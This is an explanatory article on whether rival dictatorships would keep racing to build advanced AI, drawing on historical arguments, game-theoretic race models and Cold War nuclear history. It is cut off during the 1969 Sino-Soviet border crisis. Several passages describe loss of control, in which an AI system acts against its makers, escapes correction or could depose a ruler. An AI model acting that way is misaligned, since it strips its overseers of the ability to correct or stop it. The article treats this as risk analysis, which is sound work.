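# Would rival authoritarian regimes keep building advanced AI to counter each other?

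## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

The claim is that if the democracies gave up advanced artificial intelligence (AI), hostile authoritarian states would keep building it because each would fear what the others might build, and that giving it up would therefore change who gets advanced AI first but not prevent it. Since at least the 1970s, people have argued about whether a country that fears the results of AI could safely stop developing it. A common reply is that someone worse would carry on, and this claim applies that reply to dictatorships.

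### Terms

A regime is authoritarian if voters cannot remove its rulers through free and fair elections. This includes both party states, such as China, and personalist regimes, in which one leader makes the decisions and no party or army can check him.

"Advanced AI" is a vague term. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, while superintelligence greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all of that work. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Training and running such models takes compute, meaning chips and data centres.

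An AI race is a contest in which each side speeds up its AI development because it expects the other to do so. Two countries whose companies are both moving fast are not in a race without that expectation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) used this reasoning to deny that a race to AGI was under way, even though American officials and AI companies often spoke of one.

A race usually starts with a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safe make its rival feel less safe and arm in turn. This can happen even if neither side wants a war. In AI, the trigger would be the fear of being overtaken, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). That fear is worst if coming first brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others. A state with such a lead could shut down every other AI programme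 by force, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out. But the winner might soon lose its advantage through loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and nobody can stop or correct it. That would be as bad for the leader as for everyone else.

A unilateral halt is one state's decision to stop developing advanced AI whatever the others do. A moratorium is a halt that several states observe together, and it depends on verification, the means of checking that each party complies. Without an agreement, a state might still try to hold a rival back. It could use deterrence, which prevents an action by threatening harm that outweighs the gain, or launch a preventive attack to stop the rival from gaining a capability it does not yet have.

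### Early versions of the argument

In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, the Stanford roboticist Hans Moravec (1978) asked why any sane person would not delay intelligent machines for as long as possible. His answer was that societies evolve through competition, as organisms do, and those that expand fastest come to dominate the rest. He argued that if the United States unilaterally halted technological development, it would soon fall to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its own trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would then have little influence.

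Moravec was writing about technology as a whole, which makes his conclusion easier to reach than the one about AI. A country that gave up all technical progress would weaken in every field at once, while one that gave up only training the most capable AI models would keep its aircraft, factories and medicine. His argument therefore applies to AI only if AI by itself decides which societies prevail. It also depends little on dictatorship. The Soviet Union was a dictatorship, but many of America's trading partners were democracies, and Moravec thought an America that gave up progress would lose out to them just as surely. He also opposed a moratorium. He thought that if the whole human race gave up progress, it would almost certainly die out, because sooner or later it would face a virus or an asteroid that a stagnant species could not handle.

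The AI researcher Hugo de Garis applied the argument to intelligent machines in an essay written in 1989 and published in 1990. He called the machines "artilects", short for artificial intellects, and thought engineers might build them within 20 to 50 years. He expected military powers to insist that they could not stop, in case the other side built smarter robot soldiers. He concluded that only a world state could enforce a ban. Since a full one was unlikely to exist in time, he wanted at least a skeleton world government within a generation.

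De Garis made no distinction between free and unfree countries. In his account, military powers simply fear each other, which puts him closer to the claim about rival dictatorships than most of the people who came after him. But he accepted that some machines would be intelligent and still completely obedient, and he kept the word "artilect" for those that redesign themselves and escape human control. A general who fears the enemy's robot soldiers has a good reason to want obedient ones, but it is much less clear why that fear would lead him to build machines that obey nobody.

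In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is terrified of it. By "singularity" he meant the point at which intelligence greater than ours drives progress and the old ways of predicting the future stop working. In his view, each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first."

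Vinge assumes that someone else will always have the skill and equipment to carry on, and that nobody can stop them. He does not say who, and it could as easily be a company as a dictator. His claim also fits awkwardly with the rest of his essay, where he argues that people could not keep a superhuman machine confined and that it would not be humanity's tool. A government that believed him would see no competitive advantage in taking the final step. The best reply on his behalf is probably that every step along the way brings an advantage, and nobody can tell in advance which one is the last.

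*Accelerating AI* (McGinnis, 2010), by a law professor at Northwestern University, is the fullest early statement of the claim about bad regimes in particular. McGinnis was answering Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems, who wanted humanity to relinquish the technologies that lead to human-level AI. He replied that governments could not regulate AI research "without empowering the worst nations on earth." If the United States alone gave up AI, he argued, rogue nations would have even more incentive to develop it. He thought a global agreement would fail as nuclear disarmament had, and cited Iran and North Korea as proof of how hard it is to talk such governments out of a weapon. Compliance would also be harder to check than with nuclear weapons, because a bomb takes large, recognisable facilities, whereas AI research "can be done in a garage" or at institutions no richer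 than colleges.

McGinnis's idea that AI could be built in a garage has aged badly. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure, although Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, note that actual spending has lagged far behind. If leading AI costs anything like that, McGinnis's argument is weaker, because a poor and isolated state may be unable to build AGI even if it badly wants to, and inspectors would have something large to look for. He also thought the fear of uncontrollable machines "overblown", so in his account a dictator has much to gain from AI and little to fear from it.

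Shulman and Armstrong reintroduced that danger in a 2011 paper. Their argument starts from an intelligence explosion, a runaway process that the statistician I. J. Good described in the 1960s, in which a machine that is better than people at designing machines designs a better one, which then designs a better one still. They doubted that drones and other automated weapons would upset the balance between the leading militaries, because a state that lags slightly can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But in an intelligence explosion, a rival only months behind might be many generations behind in technology, far enough for the leader to disarm it safely even if it had nuclear weapons. They pointed out that the first five nuclear powers first tested their bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and gaps that long would give the leader more than enough time to gain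 such an advantage.

This explains why AI alone could settle the contest, which Moravec's argument did not. It holds only if progress speeds up very sharply once AI takes over the research and the speed-up stays inside one country's programme. Spying is an obvious problem for the second condition. Shulman and Armstrong mention that the Soviet nuclear test of 1949 drew on extensive espionage against the American bomb project.

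They added the risk of accidental catastrophe. A disaster would strike everybody, while the benefits of coming first would go to one state, so each state has a reason to trade safety for speed. The powers most optimistic or careless about the danger would be the most likely to take the lead. They later put this trade-off into a simple game-theoretic model. But a shared danger also gives states a reason to agree. Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states would gain more from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, though they would find it harder to make work, because a state that cheated in secret might become too powerful for anyone to punish.

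### The argument in 2026

The best-known current version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that if every company in the democracies slowed down or stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going." He argues that the technology is worth too much to them, economically and militarily, and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. He was writing about "powerful AI," by which he means systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks and run in millions of copies.

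A paragraph later, Amodei proposed slowing the autocracies down by a few years by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment. This conflicts somewhat with the claim that they would "simply keep going", because if outsiders can take away the means, they partly control whether a regime continues. He went a little further in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) called for slower progress and for attempts to coordinate with authoritarian governments as well, provided that someone could verify their compliance. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), he still held that an outright pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build AI first. He has a commercial interest in the question, since he runs a company that sells frontier AI. *Against racing to AGI* describes a clearer case of such interest, in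 which OpenAI argued that certain regulations, including some on copyrighted material, would hurt America's chances against China.

Politicians make a shorter version of the claim. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said in September 2026 that a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, repeated the remark. The Chinese experts quoted in it saw little difference between Johnson and Amodei because they thought both wanted to contain China. State media are a poor guide to what Chinese leaders privately think, but the experts' reaction fairly illustrates a security dilemma, since even an American proposal to slow down looked to them like a hostile move.

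Nearly everyone in this debate is thinking of one democracy and one dictatorship, usually the United States and China, which leaves a gap in the argument. If the democracies really stopped, China would no longer have to fear the rival with the strongest AI companies, unless it suspected the Americans of carrying on in secret. Chinese leaders might continue anyway, for money, for control at home, or to get so far ahead that no one could catch them, but then they would be building for gain. Fear could keep the race going after a genuine halt by the democracies only if at least two authoritarian regimes were able to build advanced AI and worried about each other.

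A regime that builds advanced AI out of fear might stop if it could be sure its rival had stopped too, whereas one that builds it for gain would treat the rival's halt as an opportunity.

### Four conditions

The claim about rival dictatorships therefore depends on four conditions, which concern motive, means, object and restraint. It fails if any one of them fails, so it is weaker than it sounds. Even if each condition is likely, all four together may be unlikely. For example, if each had an 80 per cent chance of holding and the four were independent, all of them would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate, because the conditions are surely not independent. A regime without good chips may settle for drones, for instance.

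Motive means that each regime fears the other, and its AI in particular. If Russian intelligence discovered a Chinese data centre much larger than any Chinese company could need, Russia would have this motive if it responded with its own programme, but not if it ignored the discovery or rented time on the Chinese machines. Both governments being authoritarian is not enough to establish a motive. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to Amodei that authoritarianism is an internal characteristic of a country, and that the question should be whether the country is aggressive. This seems right, but a security dilemma can start without an aggressor if neither side can be sure of the other, and it is hard to be sure of secretive governments.

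The means are the chips, talent and money needed to build advanced AI. In May 2026 Anthropic described compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models and said that democracies held a substantial lead in it. The company lobbies for export controls on chips, so it has a stake in that description. If the description is accurate, an authoritarian regime could fear its neighbour and still make little progress. At least two authoritarian regimes would also need the means. If China were the only one, it would have no authoritarian rival at the frontier to race against.

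The claim is about general AI, but much of what dictatorships buy as AI is narrower. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes how rulers use AI to watch opponents and make repression cheaper, but adds that it is less able to predict and pre-empt dissent on a large scale than its reputation suggests. Neither police face tracking nor drones require anything close to AGI. Two dictatorships could compete over surveillance and drones for decades, and we would learn very little from their rivalry about whether either would build a superintelligence.

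The last condition is that no threat, attack or agreement actually holds the regimes back. Talks alone do not count. When Xi Jinping visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold an AI dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists all the results, and none of them limits AI development. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House called the forum a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November. Dodge and Hochberg would expect nothing from a stricter deal either. They hold that Beijing favours arms control for AI because it intends to cheat and because it is behind, and that meaningful verification against an adversary is almost impossible. Their evidence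 for the cheating is mostly China's record on trade agreements, plus Germany after Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War. None of those cases involved two dictatorships competing over a technology that might escape the control of both.

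## Does the logic of rivalry force both sides to keep building?

Suppose two authoritarian regimes fear each other, and both have the chips and money to build superintelligence. Whether they have to keep building depends mostly on what each would do if it were sure the other had stopped. Two simple games from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lead to opposite answers.

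### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would rather hold back together than race together. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if it is confident the other will too. The tables below rank the outcomes for regimes A and B from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's ranking first.

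| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma differ only in how a regime ranks its two best outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it most prefers to race while its rival holds back, so it has reason to speed up even if it fully trusts the rival's promise to hold back. In the trust dilemma, it most prefers that both hold back, and it races only because it expects the rival to race. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by switching alone. The only one in the prisoner's dilemma is for both to race, while the trust dilemma has a second, in which both hold back.

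The claim that rival dictatorships would inevitably keep building holds only if they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by building whatever the other does. But the claim is about fear, and a regime that builds only out of fear is in a trust dilemma, where it would stop if it trusted its rival to stop too. Two such regimes might still race, perhaps for decades, but the race would not be inevitable.

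Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They assume, as people who favor racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states put their own survival first. If so, a state that races invites its rivals to attack before it finishes. It also risks losing control of a system that, by assumption, can defeat a great power's army, and whoever runs that system could seize power at home. A state that cares about survival should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

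Much of this conclusion depends on Katzke and Futerman's assumption that states seek survival and security rather than expansion. That assumption excludes the regime that would most want to race even if its rivals didn't. It is a fair assumption for answering the claim that dictatorships will race out of fear, but it doesn't help answer the claim that one of them wants to rule the world.

Even states that fear losing control of AI may hold back only if they are very confident that their rivals will too. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which America is close to building superintelligence. It sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if it doesn't. If a Chinese victory would be as bad as losing control, America builds. By the same logic, a dictator who puts his own risk of losing control at 10 per cent must be at least 90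 per cent sure that his rival will hold back before he does the same. If he puts the risk at 50 per cent, he needs to be only 50 per cent sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still work, but this is true only if rulers think the danger is large.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a rule for when the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, nothing changes if neither side builds, and a state that builds alone wins unless it loses control of its AI, which is a catastrophe. If catastrophe is k times as bad as victory is good, the state prefers mutual restraint to building alone once the chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + k). That threshold is 50 per cent if k is 1, 10 per cent if k is 9, and 1 per cent if k is 99.

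The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent for superintelligence. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, he reasoned, but building a superintelligence and using it would be the same act, so a state that waited would have nothing left to retaliate with. Ash concluded that a state must race unless it thinks doom is much more likely than not. His point about retaliation explains why a trust dilemma could easily end in a race. But it doesn't create a prisoner's dilemma, because how badly a state would suffer from losing doesn't affect whether it would rather race alone or have both sides stop.

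None of this shows what rulers will do. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, compares AI developers to cities that haul wooden horses through their own gates because their enemies are doing the same, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. She argues that people can race even when it isn't in their interest. This weakens the case for racing but supports the prediction that dictatorships will race, since a ruler who is wrongly convinced that advanced AI will benefit the regime will keep building it.

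### What makes a race more dangerous

If the game the regimes are in depends on the level of danger, it matters how much danger a race would create. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) formally models Shulman and Armstrong's suggestion that competitors would trade safety for speed. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability between zero and some maximum, then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If it doesn't work, it causes a disaster for everyone.

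A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival's AI works. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. With enmity at 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
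| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

Halving the enmity would cut the three-team figures to 0, 25 and about 32 per cent. More information can increase the danger, because a team that knows a rival is just behind it has a reason to skimp on safety, and a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. A team that knows nothing can't tell whether gambling would help. Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own strength and strength matters much more than risk-taking. In that case the weak teams are the ones that gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

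However, no team in this model can decline to race. The most cautious option is to race with full precautions, so we can use the model to study how bad a race would be, but not whether two regimes would enter one. The model also leaves out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a new technology before learning how to make it safe, or wait and learn more. In the model, a state that is far behind the leader, or only moderately hostile to it, does not use the risky version unless it catches up. A bitter rival that is only somewhat behind does use it, because taking the risk is its best hope. The shared danger falls if that rival catches up.

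They also found that making a technology safer can make a race more dangerous. Suppose two regimes both hold back a system because it has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Engineers then halve the risk, and both regimes decide that 10 per cent is acceptable and deploy it. The system is safer, but the chance that it causes a catastrophe has risen from zero to at least 10 per cent. Economists call this risk compensation. It is a problem only where fear of the technology was holding the rivals back, since states that would have deployed it anyway are better off with a safer version.

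*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) generalizes the 2013 model by adding luck, so the state with the higher score is likely but not certain to win. How likely depends on the race's "decisiveness". In a very decisive race, the smallest lead determines the winner, while in an indecisive one, a weak state often wins by chance. More decisive races are usually more dangerous because a small cut in safety greatly raises a state's odds of winning.

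This partly reverses the finding about information. When states learn each other's capabilities, some discover that they are nearly tied and take more risks, while others discover that they are far apart and take fewer. The first effect is larger in a very decisive race, so secrecy is safer there, but openness is safer otherwise. In one simulation with high enmity, secrecy became safer at a decisiveness of about 6, on a scale that starts at zero and has no upper limit.

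Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately feared that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. Khrushchev seems to have hoped that a large enough lead would discourage his rival, but his boast, which nobody could check, made the Americans hurry to catch up. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

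They also considered regime type, and assumed that autocracies would suffer less from a disaster because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. On that assumption, having more autocracies in the race makes it more dangerous, whatever the rivals know about each other. Democracies add to the danger by cutting back on safety when they face a reckless opponent. But the assumption is doubtful, because a dictator who tolerates heavy losses among his soldiers might still fear an AI that escaped control and could kill or depose him.

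Emery-Xu and colleagues' model also puts the states in the race from the start. They acknowledge this, and point out that most countries have never had a nuclear weapons programme. A model that let states stay out might explain why.

### Returns along the way

A state can race for years before anyone builds AGI, and it earns something from its AI in the meantime. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the American research institute RAND, took this into account. They began with a single choice between developing AGI at a baseline pace and speeding up at the expense of safety. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives the smaller amount B. If either one speeds up, both pay a cost c for the extra danger. A country that keeps to the baseline pace while the other speeds up still comes first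 with probability x, which is less than half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > c$$

The left side is what a country gains by speeding up against a rival that doesn't. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3, speeding up raises a country's chance of coming first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 1.6. Each country then speeds up whatever the other does if the shared cost is 1, but the game is a trust dilemma if the shared cost is 3.

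Abraham and colleagues then let the countries invest in round after round until AGI arrives. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and each country collects an interim return. If countries stick to the pace they choose at the start, restraint holds as long as

$$\frac{1-p}{p}\left[(0.5-x)(A-B)-c\right] < R_{slow} - R_{fast}$$

where the right side is how much more a country earns per round by staying slow than by speeding up alone. In the example with a cost of 1, the bracket comes to 0.6. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, staying slow needs to pay only about 0.07 more per round than speeding up. If the chance is 50 per cent, it needs to pay 0.6 more. So a belief that AGI is close makes restraint much harder to sustain.

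A country that can sell its models, or use them in its army and factories, probably gains more by improving them quickly than by staying slow. Those interim returns push it towards racing and could turn a mild trust dilemma back into a prisoner's dilemma. A regime short of chips or cash might gain more by staying slow, since speeding up would take resources away from everything else.

Repeated play also lets countries punish each other. Each could go slowly until the other speeds up, and race from then on. If AGI looks distant enough, this threat can sustain restraint even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that both countries do better going slowly together than racing together and can detect cheating. Abraham and colleagues also assume that both countries have the same beliefs about the costs and the timeline, but two secretive governments may well not.

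A later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both sides end up sabotaging each other. The paper then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when it adds dangers that build up over time and threaten both sides, such as misuse and loss of control. The two RAND papers reach different conclusions about whether repetition helps, so the fact that rivals will meet again is not enough to predict restraint.

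### When would a pause pay?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) test the claim most directly in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* They ask when a self-interested state would pause its work on superintelligence, and conclude that a moratorium can suit both sides if they fear loss of control enough. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, but their model is simple enough for anyone to check.

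Two states each choose to race or to pause. Four quantities describe their situation:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in compute, research and wealth. It is zero if the two are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is how bad a catastrophe would be, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1. It can be greater than 1.
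- The technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck there is in the race. With a low σ, a small lead nearly guarantees victory.

Each choice has a safety level, s, which is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. The 0.85 means that if a racing state wins, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers, and it could easily be too high or too low.

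A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If r is the rival's safety level, a state can therefore expect

$$p_{win}\,[s-(1-s)C] + p_{lose}\,[r(1-W)-(1-r)C]$$

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is one half when the two are evenly matched (Δ = 0). Racing while the rival pauses multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^B, where B = (1 − s)/σ and s is the racing state's safety level.

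A state will then pause if its rival is pausing, provided that

$$C \geq \frac{W}{1-s}\,(1-e^{-B})\,q - 1$$

and it will pause even if its rival is racing, provided that

$$C \geq \frac{sW}{1-s}\,(e^{B}-1)\,q - 1$$

As before, s is the safety level of racing, and q is the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. Each formula gives one threshold for the leader (q = 1 − P) and one for the laggard (q = P), so there are four in all.

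The thresholds divide the possible situations into four types. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the only stable outcome is a race. In "Trust", both racing and pausing are stable, and each state does what it expects the other to do. In "Safe Harmony", both states pause. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

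For two equal rivals with W = 1 and σ = 0.2, racing while the other pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 68 per cent. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.577 − 0.102C, so racing is better only if C is below about 0.76. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.425 − 0.15C and pausing is worth 0.321 − 0.102C, so pausing is better only if C is above about 2.16. The table gives these thresholds, along with those for a smaller winner's advantage and for a race with less luck.

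| W | σ | Each races whatever the other does | Trust decides | Each pauses whatever the other does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | C below 0.76 | C from 0.76 to 2.16 | C above 2.16 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | C below 0.23 | C from 0.23 to 1.22 | C above 1.22 |
| 1 | 0.1 | C below 1.59 | C from 1.59 to 8.86 | C above 8.86 |

When W is 1, a safe defeat is worth 0, so a C of 0.76 means the drop from defeat to catastrophe is about three-quarters as large as the drop from victory to defeat. Anyone who takes human extinction seriously would probably put C far higher. On these numbers, rivalry alone does not force two equal states to race.

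Unequal rivals are a bigger problem. Suppose the leader would win 80 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and W and σ are again 1 and 0.2. The leader then pauses whatever the laggard does once C exceeds about 0.27, but the laggard keeps racing until C reaches about 1.8. Between those values the result is Subversion, with the weaker state still building. That state resembles the frustrated laggard that Stafford and colleagues describe.

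In this model, a state that pauses can still win, only more slowly and with no risk of catastrophe. If it pauses while an equally matched rival races, it still wins about a third of the time. Pausing here is closer to very careful development than to a halt, so holding back looks better than it would under a real moratorium.

Suppose instead that pausing meant stopping, and that both sides valued a world without superintelligence at 0.5, halfway between victory and defeat. A state that raced alone would then be certain to come first. With the same 15 per cent risk and W = 1, it would be tempted to race alone until C reached about 2.3, instead of 0.76. Safe Harmony would also disappear, because a state that stopped while its rival raced would face the same risk of catastrophe as before but have no chance of winning. It would always do better to race as well. The game would be a prisoner's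 dilemma when C was below about 2.3 and a trust dilemma at any higher value.

The first RAND model has a similar problem, because one country is certain to build AGI even if both hold back to baseline development. These models are therefore better evidence that rivals might build carefully than that they would stop. If the worry is that dictatorships would keep building at all, it would be justified even if both built carefully.

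Roussel and colleagues describe σ, the uncertainty in their model, partly as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one side always wins. A state that thought the whole project might fail would have another reason to save its money.

### Two autocracies

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing. Their evidence is mostly open letters from scientists, polls of Americans, and government action such as Britain's 2023 AI safety summit. In a dictatorship, the ruler's beliefs are what matter, and polls of Americans are weak evidence of those. The calculations below use the same model, with equal rivals, W = 1 and σ = 0.2, to illustrate how an autocrat's position might differ. They do not estimate what any real ruler thinks.

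Defeat might be worse for a dictator than for a president. A president who loses an international contest can retire, but a dictator may lose his regime and his life. If he cares only about himself, a rival's victory might be no worse for him than the end of the world, which would make C zero. Racing would then be his better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival pauses, racing is worth 0.58 to him, compared with 0.5 for pausing. If the rival races, racing is worth about 0.43, compared with 0.32 for pausing.

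But two autocracies might have less to fear from each other than from a democracy. A dictator who defeats another dictator may want territory or obedience without caring how the loser governs his own people. That would be a reason to set W at 0.7 instead of 1, which would lower the point at which trust begins to matter from 0.76 to 0.23. Which effect is larger probably depends on the two regimes and how they have treated each other.

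Bad news may not reach him. Suppose the true risk of racing is 15 per cent, but his officials tell him it is 5 per cent because they are afraid to delay his favourite project. If racing still brings the same gain in speed, C would have to reach about 4.3, rather than 0.76, before he would join a rival in pausing. The same thing could happen in a democracy, or in a company with an impatient chief executive, but journalists and courts there have a better chance of finding out.

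Trust is the hardest to judge. In the range where it decides the outcome, the confidence a state needs in its rival depends heavily on C:

| Cost of catastrophe, C | How sure a state must be that its rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 94% |
| 1 | 70% |
| 2 | 6% |

Two regimes that routinely lie to each other might never reach 94 per cent trust, but they could probably reach 6 per cent. Low trust therefore makes a race likely only if the rulers are not very afraid of the AI itself.

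### More rounds, more rivals and politics at home

Most of these figures come from a two-player game played once. Real governments would watch each other for years and could change course. Roussel and colleagues expect that, in a longer game, a state would pause until further safety work was worth less to it than getting ahead of its rival, so a pause that made sense one year might end the next. Their game also stops when somebody builds superintelligence, but in reality the loser might still build its own, which would add a second chance of catastrophe.

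A third rival makes restraint harder. In the 2013 model, going from two teams to three raised the chance of disaster in all three rows of the table. Restraint also requires more trust. If a ruler needs to be 70 per cent sure that nobody else is racing, and he has two rivals who decide independently, he has to be about 84 per cent sure of each. Two dictatorships would face this problem even after the democracies had stopped, because both would have to wonder whether the Americans had really stopped.

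Finally, these models treat each state as a single decision-maker. Roussel and colleagues give the example of the United States, where a party that faces an election every four years may put winning ahead of the country's long-term interests. Dictators don't face such elections, but some of their generals, security chiefs and heads of state companies would lose money or influence if AI development stopped. A ruler who fears a coup more than an invasion might want better AI to watch his own officers, and he would still want it if all his foreign rivals gave theirs up.

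## What did rival dictatorships do with earlier weapons?

We can use a model to work out what a frightened ruler would do if he reasoned well, but not whom he fears or how much. The history of earlier weapons gives some evidence of both. In the second half of the twentieth century, three pairs of neighbouring dictatorships had reason to worry about each other's weapons: China and the Soviet Union, Argentina and Brazil, and Iraq and Iran.

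### China and the Soviet Union

Mao Zedong authorised China's nuclear weapons programme largely in response to American threats, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Soviet Union was China's ally at the time. In September 1954 Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen, an island just off the mainland that the Nationalist government on Taiwan held. The United States backed the Nationalists and threatened China with nuclear attack. On 15 January 1955 the Communist Party's leaders met in secret and approved the weapons programme, code-named 02.

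Mao may have wanted a bomb even if the United States had retreated from Asia, though a retreat would have removed his most urgent reason for building one. On a visit to Moscow in early 1950, he watched a film of the first Soviet nuclear test, and Stalin indicated that Soviet weapons could protect China too. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, argue that the visit made Mao more determined to have a Chinese bomb instead of relying on Soviet protection.

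The Soviet help that followed had much more to do with Nikita Khrushchev's hold on power than with Soviet security. When Mao asked for assistance in October 1954, Khrushchev told him that China didn't need its own weapons and offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia think he offered the reactor only because he was still fighting for the leadership in Moscow and wanted Mao's support. In June 1957 he nearly lost the leadership, and Mao backed him again. Khrushchev rewarded him with help on enriching uranium, extracting plutonium, designing warheads and building missiles, arming a neighbour that later Soviet leaders would come to fear.

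Soviet help did not last. In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow, and Khrushchev began to fear that Mao was too belligerent to handle nuclear weapons responsibly. In June 1959 he broke a promise to send China a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 the last Soviet nuclear advisers had gone home. Many Chinese projects stalled because equipment had not arrived or designs were incomplete. But China already had the beginnings of a nuclear industry, and it tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed the programme considerably but did not weaken Mao's resolve, and may have strengthened it.

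By then the two countries were enemies. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on Zhenbao, an uninhabited island in the Ussuri River. *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (Gerson 2010) describes the conflict as a nearly perfect security dilemma. The Soviet Union had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before and was massing troops near China, so Mao wanted to show that it could not bully him. Soviet leaders thought China was becoming more aggressive and retaliated. On 13 August Soviet forces with tanks and helicopters killed 38 Chinese soldiers on the border of Xinjiang, in China's far west.

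Five days later, over lunch in Washington, a Soviet diplomat named Boris Davydov asked an American official what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Burr (2001) notes in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* that Davydov was a KGB officer. Moscow put similar questions to foreign communist parties, and Soviet bombers had already practised strikes on Chinese nuclear sites in June. The United States had itself sounded out Moscow in the early 1960s about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme, and Moscow had declined.

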